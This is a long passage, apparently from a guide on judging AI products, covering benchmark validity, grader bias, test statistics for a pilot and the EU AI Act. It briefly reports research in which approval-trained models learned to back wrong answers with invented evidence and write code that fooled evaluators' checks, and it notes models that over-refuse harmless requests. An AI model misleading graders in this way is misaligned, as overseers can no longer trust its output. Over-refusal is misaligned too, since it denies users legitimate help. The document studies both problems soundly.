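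This kind of enforcement gives buyers limited protection. It usually begins after a company has made its claims, whereas the EU AI Act sets requirements that some systems must meet before sale. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 to June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later. An organisation that misjudges a product when the seller has said nothing false, as apparently happened at Deloitte, may have no legal claim against anyone.

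### Why these cases can't show how common the problem is

These cases became public because someone found an error, objected to a claim or went to court. Sellers with accurate figures seldom make the news, and neither do hospitals that test a product and decide against it. The cases therefore can't show what share of AI products sellers misdescribe, or whether fluent products mislead buyers more often than products that give only a risk score.

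The evidence also varies in strength. Deloitte confirmed its own errors, and Wong and colleagues measured the sepsis model's performance. Workado settled without admitting anything, Pieces denied the allegations, and the eight states still have to prove theirs. A settlement may reflect the cost of a lawsuit as much as the strength of the case.

Even a proven false claim may not be what persuaded the buyer. WilmerHale writes that the accuracy figures led four hospitals to share patient data with Pieces. The hospitals may also have run trials or spoken to other customers, but someone filing a complaint against the seller would have little reason to mention that.

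Such records contain almost no cases of under-ascription. A clinic that rejects a summarising tool because of one odd error may lose hundreds of hours of staff time, but it has no refund to claim and no one to sue, so its misjudgement stays out of the public record.

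## What a test score can support

Workado's advertised accuracy came from a real test, but the test didn't use the kind of text the company sold the tool to check. A buyer who relies on a published score has to work out which uses the result applies to. Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Suppose a law firm is considering an AI research assistant whose seller reports that the underlying model scored 90% on a bar exam (an invented figure). People generally have to pass this exam to practise law, so the score sounds like evidence that the model can do legal work. Journalists draw the same conclusion. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2023 Forbes story about GPT-4 beating 90% of the people who take the bar exam.

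### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they test for qualities that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a quality a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its users say it measures.

In one example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. Once she says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to consider other explanations. It might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. So she looks for results that would differ depending on which trait the test measures. She finds that high scorers also seem tense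 to people who know them and think less clearly after electric shocks, as anxious people would, but that scores are almost unrelated to career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

The bar exam score fits the claim that the model can reason about law, but Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that narrower descriptions fit such results equally well. The model may only be good at legal questions that come with all the necessary text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Any of these descriptions would explain the exam score, but they differ in what they imply about whether the model can find current cases, compare them and write a memo with citations. More exam questions of the same type wouldn't show which description is right, just as asking a model for more definitions wouldn't show whether it can apply them.

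Cronbach and Meehl distinguish construct validity from other kinds, which need different evidence:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | What the law firm would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The score reflects the quality in question and not something else. | Does the score come from legal reasoning, or from memory of published exams? |
| Content | The questions are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. | How much of the firm's work resembles exam questions? |
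| Criterion | Scores go with an independent measure of what the user cares about. | Do models with higher exam scores write more accurate memos? |
| Predictive | Scores go with a criterion that someone measures later. | Do exam scores predict how many errors the firm will find over the next six months? |

Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity. A buyer with good evidence of it may not need to settle the question about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but does care about something a block test predicts. Similarly, a firm that knew a model's exam scores predicted accurate memos wouldn't have to decide whether the model reasons.

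However, that evidence covers only the work that the exam scores were compared with. To use the assistant for a new type of case, a partner has to rely on some general idea of what it can do, so it matters which capacity the exam measured.

### What benchmark authors report

Andrew Bean, who led the study of patients using chatbots, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of benchmark validity described here so far. It examined 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined the capacity it was testing, chose its tasks and justified its conclusions.

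- 78.2% of the papers defined the capacity, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Of the papers, 21.8% don't define the capacity and another 37.4% (0.478 × 78.2%) use a contested definition, for a total of 59%. Harmlessness, for example, has no agreed definition, so using a contested one isn't necessarily a fault. But two products with the same harmlessness score may therefore have passed tests of different things.

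Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people, which can leave out important parts of the work. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles awkward ones. A bar exam question also supplies the relevant facts, which a client may leave out.

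The lack of statistics matters when a buyer compares two products. Suppose a rival model scores 87% to the first model's 90%, and each answered a separate set of 200 questions. The margin of error on the difference, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 200) = 0.062

The three-point lead could therefore be anywhere from a nine-point lead to a three-point deficit. The sellers would need about 870 questions per model to reduce the margin of error to three points. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually require fewer.

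The review has weaknesses. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and a paper that doesn't discuss validity may still describe a good test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they are more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some models had been trained on the originals.

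An average can also hide the result a buyer needs. On a test of ten equally weighted subjects, a model could score 90% by getting 90% of the questions right in every subject, or by getting everything right in nine subjects and everything wrong in the tenth. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish the result for each question, and presents a collection of over 10.7 million answers from 444 models to show that this is feasible. With those results, a tax firm could check how a model did on the tax questions.

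Developers have a commercial interest in high scores, and the published figure doesn't always come from the product on sale. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta used different models for different benchmarks. They also criticise the arrangement behind FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create it, and the two kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath result. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the questions. There is no evidence here that it broke the agreement, but readers of the o3 result didn't know to ask whether it had.

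### Whether different benchmarks measure different capacities

A seller may offer several scores, such as one for legal knowledge and one for legal reasoning. These are separate pieces of evidence only if the tests measure different capacities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) investigated this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They expected two reasoning tests to rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would.

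Capability tests often didn't distinguish one ability from another. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models about as similarly as two tests of reasoning did. The law firm should therefore be wary of counting high scores on both as two separate reasons to buy.

Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Bias may be several uncorrelated traits, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made. Still, a buyer can't assume that a model that does well on one bias test will do well on another.

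BBQ, a popular bias test, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Developers often report that score as the only bias result for a new commercial model, so a reported improvement may only mean that the model reasons better.

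Some tests do measure what their labels suggest. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, so researchers created separate tests of excessive refusal. A buyer who sees only the score for refusing harmful requests could choose an assistant that won't discuss a murder case with a criminal lawyer.

Scores on different capability tests correlate partly because larger models do better at nearly everything. A researcher looking for the ability that a set of scores has in common may therefore find only model size. In his Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to separate ability from size with a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences a system's capabilities, and these influence its scores, which also contain measurement error. Earlier methods left out either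 size or measurement error. The new model fitted the data better than the standard method in psychology, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the standard method in computer science.

Most leading developers don't publish the size of their models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. He examined a public leaderboard of 12 benchmarks from July 2026. Four were "economic" benchmarks, designed to resemble paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. He tested whether these four measured anything a general score would miss, using two methods on the 96 model configurations with complete results.

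The structural test looked for a distinct ability behind the economic scores, after allowing for release date. It found none. The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one general ability or three. It measured the improvement as

ΔMSE = MSE(one ability) − MSE(three abilities)

where MSE is the average squared error of the predictions. For the economic benchmarks, the improvement was 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Three abilities thus predicted the scores better than one, which suggests that a single index does lose information.

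The two results are compatible. The same three abilities also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, so the lost information isn't specific to economic work. The improvement is small, since always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 on the scale Zhu used. It also reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods. A buyer will mostly see general ability again in the economic scores, with a little extra detail.

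### How far scores predict work

The best defence of benchmarks is that models that do well on one tend to do well on others. In Zhu's data, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found an average of 0.73 across 591 models and 12 tests. If scores were mostly luck or the quirks of particular questions, tests by different authors on different subjects wouldn't rank models so consistently. The economic benchmarks also correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, so academic scores alone allow a good guess at how a model will do on tasks that resemble professional work.

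These correlations describe a wide range of models, but a buyer usually chooses among a few of the best. If two scores have a correlation of r, models that tie on one will still vary on the other, with a spread of about √(1 − r²) times the spread across all models. For r = 0.79, this is 0.61, so knowing the index score removes only about 39% of the spread. That is enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but not to choose between two leaders.

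Epoch AI, for example, has an index that combines many benchmarks, and it also gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that the two models were roughly level on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the staff-graded tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

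None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, so an average score of 82% doesn't mean that a model could take over 82% of the job. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

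In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggested why benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a model does real work. Benchmark authors often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models rather than to match what people do in a job. Developers also sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as schools prepare students for an exam.

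Combining scores can hide differences too. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessors of the November models, had similar index scores of 166 and 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. A company that chose a coding tool by the overall index would have made a worse choice.

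Epoch's result is still one organisation's experience with its own tasks. Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although they found it poor at software engineering. Both groups meant to test valuable work, but they disagree about which model does it better. The tasks or the grading may explain the difference. The law firm couldn't tell from either overall result which model writes the better legal memo.

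### When style sways the graders

People who grade answers by hand can be misled by the same features of an answer that mislead users. Developers may make this worse when they train models on human approval. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

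The models learned, without being told to mislead anyone, to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple checks. These models are old, but the experiment shows how approval ratings can rise while accuracy stays the same.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators graded answers from four chatbots in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written them. They tended to reward length and the number of references, even when the references were poor or irrelevant. They also confused the grading criteria, for example by lowering an answer's correctness score because it lacked depth.

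One question was about a UNESCO charter that the researchers had made up. Gemini correctly replied that the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes to UNESCO policy as if they answered the question. None of the graders reported this. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that graders relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The evidence for this is weak, because the tasks and the forms changed between rounds and all the graders belonged to the research team. But the graders who missed the problem with Gemini's answer were academics who knew the purpose of the study, so ordinary staff may well do no better.

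Style also affects rankings based on popular votes. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In 2024 its operators introduced a correction that estimates how much of a model's success comes from style. In simplified form, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(s_A − s_B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here β is a model's strength, s measures a feature of style, such as length or the number of headings and lists, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Suppose A wins 55% of the votes, so the expression in brackets equals 0.2. If A's longer answers add 0.3 to it, A's strength relative to B is −0.1, and A would win only about 48% of votes between answers of equal length.

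Correcting scores for length and headings can go too far, because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information and deserves to win. The correction also can't remove the effect of invented evidence or of developers publishing only their best results, a practice that Kearns notes has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader, which is cheaper but introduces its own bias. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring method tended to rank models similarly, and that sharing a scoring method mattered more than being meant to test the same thing. This effect was strongest for benchmarks graded by a language model. In Epoch's test, models rated their own output above better work by people, so a model would have been a poor substitute for Epoch's human graders.

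A buyer can ask how well a seller's graders agreed with one another, but the raw percentage is misleading. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A corrected measure subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If graders would agree on 82% of answers by chance, those who agreed on 85% would score only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17 after correcting for chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may differ in the field as a whole. Even high agreement doesn't make the grades correct, since graders who all favour long answers will agree with one another.

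### From the exam to the client

The law firm might have a second piece of evidence, such as a study in which lawyers used the assistant and produced memos with few serious errors. It would be natural to put the two together: the model knows the law, and lawyers catch its remaining mistakes. Reynolds argues that two well-supported conclusions don't automatically support a third. In his notation, where Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for inference C,

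Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

The combined inference, C₂ ∘ C₁, goes through only if the first study ends where the second begins. Reynolds names five things that have to match, or that someone has to connect with further evidence. For the law firm, the comparison might look like this (the memo study is invented):

| | Exam result | Memo study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model without tools | The assistant with a search tool, plus a lawyer |
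| Population | Exam questions from many areas of law | Contract questions at another firm |
| Conditions | The question supplies all the facts | The lawyer has an hour to check each memo |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Serious errors left in the memo |
| Period | This year's model | Last year's version |

Nothing about the two studies matches, so the exam result can't strengthen the memo study. The memo study may be good evidence about contract questions by itself, in which case the firm doesn't need the exam result for that purpose. But neither study shows how the current version would do on tax questions, or how many errors a lawyer with ten minutes per memo would miss. Vendors of legal research tools similarly went beyond their evidence when they inferred that using real case databases would keep their products from hallucinating.

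Caban tries to estimate how much is lost across the stages of a single evaluation. He multiplies the validity of the tasks, of the simulated users and of the grading:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the three values were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the result would be at most 0.42. The formula is useful as a warning that moderate flaws add up, and Caban cites serious ones. In one test, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. In another, success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. But Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb, and he couldn't find a value for the grading stage in any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined. A seller who quoted a single figure for overall validity would be claiming more than anyone has measured.

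Reynolds rejects such summary figures and recommends recording the evidence for each step separately. The firm would then see that its exam result is weak evidence about memos after review, and that it has no evidence on tax. It could still use the exam score to decide which products to try on its own cases.

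## How to assess a product before relying on it

Published scores seldom cover a buyer's own work, so the buyer has to collect some evidence itself. It makes sense to start with the cheap steps, since a product that fails one of them can skip the expensive ones. Suppose an insurer that sends 50,000 letters a year about home insurance claims is considering an AI assistant to draft them (the insurer and its figures are invented).

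### State the claim and the use

The seller claims that its assistant "understands home insurance". The insurer can't test that, because almost any result would fit it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for researchers who study people using AI, includes a template for stating a result together with its limits. A claim that doesn't fit the template has usually gone beyond its evidence. The insurer can fill in most of it before running any test:

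| Part of the claim | The insurer's version |
|---|---|
| People and task | Claims staff writing to home insurance customers |
| Access to AI | Drafts from the version now on sale, with a search of the insurer's policies switched on |
| Outcome | Share of letters that go out with a serious error |
| Comparison | Similar staff writing without the assistant |
| Period | Three months |
| Not covered | Car insurance, and letters in other languages |

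The trial will then supply the size of the difference and its margin of error.

The insurer also has to decide what counts as a serious error and how many it could accept. It might count any letter that gets the amount, the deadline or the coverage decision wrong, and allow at most 20 such letters a year to reach customers. If it settles this before anyone sees a draft, managers who already like the product can't adjust the standard to suit it. The error rate that Pieces advertised to hospitals was hard to interpret partly because it depended on the company's own definition of "severe".

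### Ask what a product without the capacity would produce

An assistant that couldn't find the right clause in a policy would still write a polite, well-organised letter citing one. A good-looking letter is therefore weak evidence that the assistant can find clauses. How weak depends on two probabilities: a, the chance of seeing this evidence if the product has the capacity, and b, the chance of seeing it if the product doesn't. For a buyer who starts out thinking both equally likely,

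P(product has the capacity | evidence) = a / (a + b)

With invented figures, two pieces of evidence compare like this:

| Evidence | a | b | Chance that the product has the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear letter that cites a clause | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Ten correct replies that no clause applies, in cases where none does | 80% | 5% | 94% |

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but a rough guess is enough to choose a test worth running. Researchers used the same idea when they removed the images from medical questions and found that GPT-5 could still answer some of them. The insurer could remove the relevant page from a policy and see whether the assistant still cites it. The insurer could also change the date of the damage so that the claim falls outside the policy, or describe the same dispute first from the customer's side and then from the claims handler's.

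A failed test needs the same care. If the assistant gets a case wrong because it couldn't read a scanned document, the insurer has learned little about how well it understands policies. The insurer can give it the text and try again in a few minutes. When the decision is about access, for example to the payment system, testers should give the assistant tools, time and good instructions and try to make it succeed.

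### Match capabilities to the task

A buyer with many possible uses for AI can't test every product on all of them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, offer a way to choose where to start. Their method, published in August, describes products and tasks in terms of the same capabilities and works in four steps:

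1. The researchers listed 18 capabilities, such as planning and working memory, and had two language models rate how much of each a benchmark question demands, from 0 to 5. They dropped two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the rest into eight.
2. They ran each AI system on 19,535 questions. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistical model estimated how far the system's ability extends on each of the eight.
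3. They asked 410 employees to choose their five most important work activities from a list of 18. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among the five capabilities it needs most.
4. They combined the two sets of results into a suitability score.

With the researchers' default settings, the score S for a system and an activity is

log S = Σₖ wₖ × cₖ

where cₖ is the system's estimated level on capability k and wₖ is the share of the points that capability received. Suppose two products differ in language and planning, and that letters depend 80% on language while scheduling repairs depends 70% on planning (again with invented figures):

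| | Language | Planning | Score for letters | Score for scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Product B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The insurer would try product A first for letters and product B first for scheduling.

In the study, matching the model to the activity made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of six systems for all 18 activities, so a buyer who took the strongest model would have made the same choice. The order of the others also changed little, because employees gave most of their points to much the same capabilities whatever the activity. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where the small model GPT-4o mini did better than its overall level would suggest.

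The profiles may be more useful for finding shared weaknesses. All six systems were strong in language, factual knowledge and social understanding but weak in planning actions and reasoning about objects. Even this pattern may not hold for a finished product, because Prunty and colleagues tested models without tools, mostly on text. They point out that software around a model can make up for some weaknesses, for example by keeping track of what has changed.

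The scores aren't probabilities of success, because employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands. They are also safer for comparing products on one task than for comparing tasks, since the same level on the language and planning scales may not represent equal ability. If the language scale gave higher scores for the same ability, every product would score higher on letters. The order of the products would stay the same, but letters would wrongly look more suitable for AI than scheduling. The researchers nevertheless compare tasks this way when they suggest which work a company should automate first.

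The researchers, whose work Accenture supported, tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, and it recovered those abilities well. But they used the same assumptions to generate the data and to analyse it, so the test doesn't show that the method works on real products. They also haven't yet compared the method's scores with results in actual jobs. They recommend using the profiles to decide which products to pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist applicants who will still have to complete a probationary period.

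### Find out what the published tests contain

A benchmark's name often gives little idea of its questions. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for searching about 70,000 questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions for it. The tool then finds benchmark questions with a similar meaning, and a model removes obvious mismatches. A search takes about five seconds.

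The tool revealed large gaps in what the benchmarks cover. When the researchers searched for tests of writing functions in the programming language Python, 87% of the questions they found were relevant, compared with 10% for the language Go. A company that works in Go would learn little from a general "coding" score made up mostly of Python questions. An ordinary keyword search showed similar gaps, so the problem is probably in the benchmarks rather than the tool.

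Relevant tests can also rank models differently. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when the researchers asked them to complete passages on the subject instead. The insurer should therefore prefer tests that ask for a written letter over multiple-choice tests.

The tool makes mistakes. Ten language-technology practitioners made 4,260 judgements of the questions it returned, scoring each as relevant (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). For new tasks that practitioners had suggested, their average score was 0.70, close to the 0.67 from the language model that served as a judge. For tasks that already had a dedicated benchmark, the practitioners' average was 0.58 and the model's was 0.88. The practitioners also often disagreed with one another, so a buyer should read the questions instead of counting them.

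If the insurer searches for test questions about refused-claim letters and finds almost none, it knows that the seller's scores don't cover this work. Any questions it finds can help it compare products with little effort, but they shouldn't be its final test, because they are public and the model may have seen them in training.

### Test on fresh cases

The final test needs cases that the model can't have seen, such as claims that arrived last month. The insurer draws 300 of them at random and has the assistant draft a letter for each. The insurer's staff answer the same claims without AI. Graders then receive all 600 letters in random order, with the same layout and nothing to indicate who or what wrote them.

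Hiding whether a person or the machine wrote each letter matters because graders who know may mark the machine's letters more harshly, or more leniently if their manager has already announced the purchase. Some will still guess the source from the style. The insurer can limit this bias by having graders check the amount, the deadline and the decision against the policy before they consider how well the letter reads.

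Suppose the graders find no serious error in the assistant's 300 drafts. If it makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean cases. Over a year, the bound means:

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors in 50,000 drafts | Errors reaching customers if reviewers catch 60% |
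|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 500 | up to 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 50 | up to 20 |

The product could therefore get all 300 cases right and still make ten times as many errors as the insurer decided it could accept. To support its limit, the insurer would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. The true number of errors may be far lower than 500, or even zero, because 500 is only an upper bound. A single serious error among the 300 cases would raise that bound to about 1.6%, or 790 drafts a year.

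### Why the cases must resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the letters the assistant will write. Suppose one claim in ten is complicated, for instance because two policies overlap, and the assistant makes a serious error in 20% of the letters about these claims and in none of the others. Its overall error rate is then 2%, or 1,000 drafts a year.

If staff test it on 300 simple claims, they will find nothing wrong, and the formula will give an upper bound of 1%, half the true rate. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 complicated claims and six serious errors, and the chance of finding no serious errors would be 0.2%. Adding more simple claims would lower the bound without making it more accurate.

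A sample can be unrepresentative in less obvious ways. Claims from July, for example, include few burst pipes. Real customers leave out dates and send contradictory emails, but cases that an employee has tidied up don't show these problems. Tidy medical cases hid large differences between models. Customers may also write differently once they know they are dealing with an AI.

If complicated claims worry the insurer most, it can test 150 complicated and 150 simple ones, then combine the results in their real proportions:

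overall error rate = 0.9 × rate for simple claims + 0.1 × rate for complicated claims

If the 150 complicated claims contained no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate for that group would be about 2%. A purely random sample of 300 claims would include only about 30 complicated ones, so even if none of those had a serious error, the upper bound would be roughly 10%.

### Test people and product together

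Customers receive the letter that an employee has approved, so the insurer also needs to know how people work with the drafts. One way to find out is to assign staff at random to work with or without the assistant and compare the letters they send. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 recommendations for such trials. They cover whether the outcome measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, how far the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support it and whether outsiders can check it. Several problems are especially likely with AI:

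| Problem | At the insurer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison group uses AI anyway. | Staff without the assistant paste claims into ChatGPT. | Record all use of AI. |
| Participants influence one another. | Staff with the assistant pass its wording to colleagues. | Assign whole teams, not individuals. |
| The product changes. | The seller updates the model in week three. | Fix the version for the trial. |
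| The measure rewards polish. | Graders give longer letters higher marks. | Count serious errors. |
| Participants aren't typical. | Only staff who like AI volunteer. | Include inexperienced and reluctant staff. |

The guidelines also recommend stronger statistical evidence than usual for announcing a new effect, with a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of 0.05. By the standard formula, this requires about 70% more participants for the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A researcher whose result may influence policy for years has good reason to meet that standard, but the insurer can reasonably act on weaker evidence because it can switch the assistant off again next month.

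The trial should also measure how many errors reviewers catch, since the 60% in the example is a guess. Suppose the insurer plants 50 serious errors in drafts and reviewers catch 30. The true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%, so of 500 serious errors a year, between 130 and 270 could reach customers. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, and reviewers who find several in one morning will be more alert than usual. Spreading the planted errors over a few weeks gives a more realistic figure.

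Reviewers would have made some of the errors they let through even without the assistant, as happened with the Spanish family doctors. Comparing reviewers with staff who work alone shows how many errors the assistant adds or removes overall.

### Release in stages and keep checking

A product that passes these tests can still fail in ways nobody thought to test, so it is safer to expand its use gradually. At first, the assistant could draft letters that nobody sends while staff write their own. Staff could then review each of its drafts before sending it. The insurer would consider letting simple letters go out with spot checks only after that. Starting in one office also means that a mistake that appears in the first week affects fewer customers.

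Expanding in stages also produces evidence with little extra work. At 50,000 letters a year, staff will review 3,000 drafts in just over three weeks. But if reviewers catch only 60% of serious errors and find none in 3,000 drafts, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3 / (0.6 × 3,000), or 0.17%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the insurer needs 5,000 reviews that find no serious errors, or a more careful check of 3,000. It should also decide in advance which results would stop the expansion, because stopping becomes harder once departments have reorganised around the product.

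After release, a monthly check of 300 random letters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious error if the rate of such errors had risen to 1%. If it had risen only to 0.2%, twice what the insurer decided to accept, the chance would be 45%. Small increases will therefore take months to detect. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking because a customer who receives a wrong refusal may not realise that the claim was valid.

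The assistant needs a new test after every significant change, even if the insurer itself has only adjusted the tone or system prompt. Rerunning the same cases each time shows what got better or worse. The test also needs some new cases, because a seller or employee who knows the fixed set may adjust the product to pass it. The contract can require the seller to announce updates and keep the old version available until the insurer has finished testing.

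The insurer should also check whether its reviewers can still spot a wrong letter, because they may lose the knowledge they need when they no longer write letters themselves.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of these steps are good practice rather than legal requirements. The main binding rules are in the EU AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products that the EU already regulates. Annex III of the Act lists the others by use, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An assistant that only drafts letters about home insurance would probably fall outside the list.

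For high-risk systems, three articles of the Act bear directly on misplaced trust:

- Article 13 covers transparency. The provider must supply instructions that explain what the system can do, how accurate it is and which circumstances may cause problems.
- Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.
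- Article 26 covers deployers. They must give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must monitor the system.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had AI training, but they still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. A deployer that wants oversight to work would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

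These duties don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes how an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

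| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
| Harmonised standards | Voluntary, but the law presumes that a system meeting them complies with the matching requirements |

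Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment delaying the Act left the human oversight duties for Annex III systems unchanged. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Until December 2027, buyers who would welcome those demands will have to ask for accuracy figures and known limitations in their contracts, because the Act doesn't yet oblige the seller to supply them.

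Article 50 already applies to many ordinary products. If the insurer put a chatbot on its website, customers would have to be told that they were talking to an AI, unless this was obvious. That notice would not help them identify wrong answers.

### What official guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 for technical staff at developers, deployers and independent testers. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks that fit an objective, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every evaluation goal, though they may help organisations short of time or expertise.

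A related NIST publication on the uncertainty in benchmark scores uses data from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each question and an AI model's accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test. It lists people who buy AI among those who could use the results. The insurer faces the same problem on a small scale when it uses 300 letters to predict the next 50,000.

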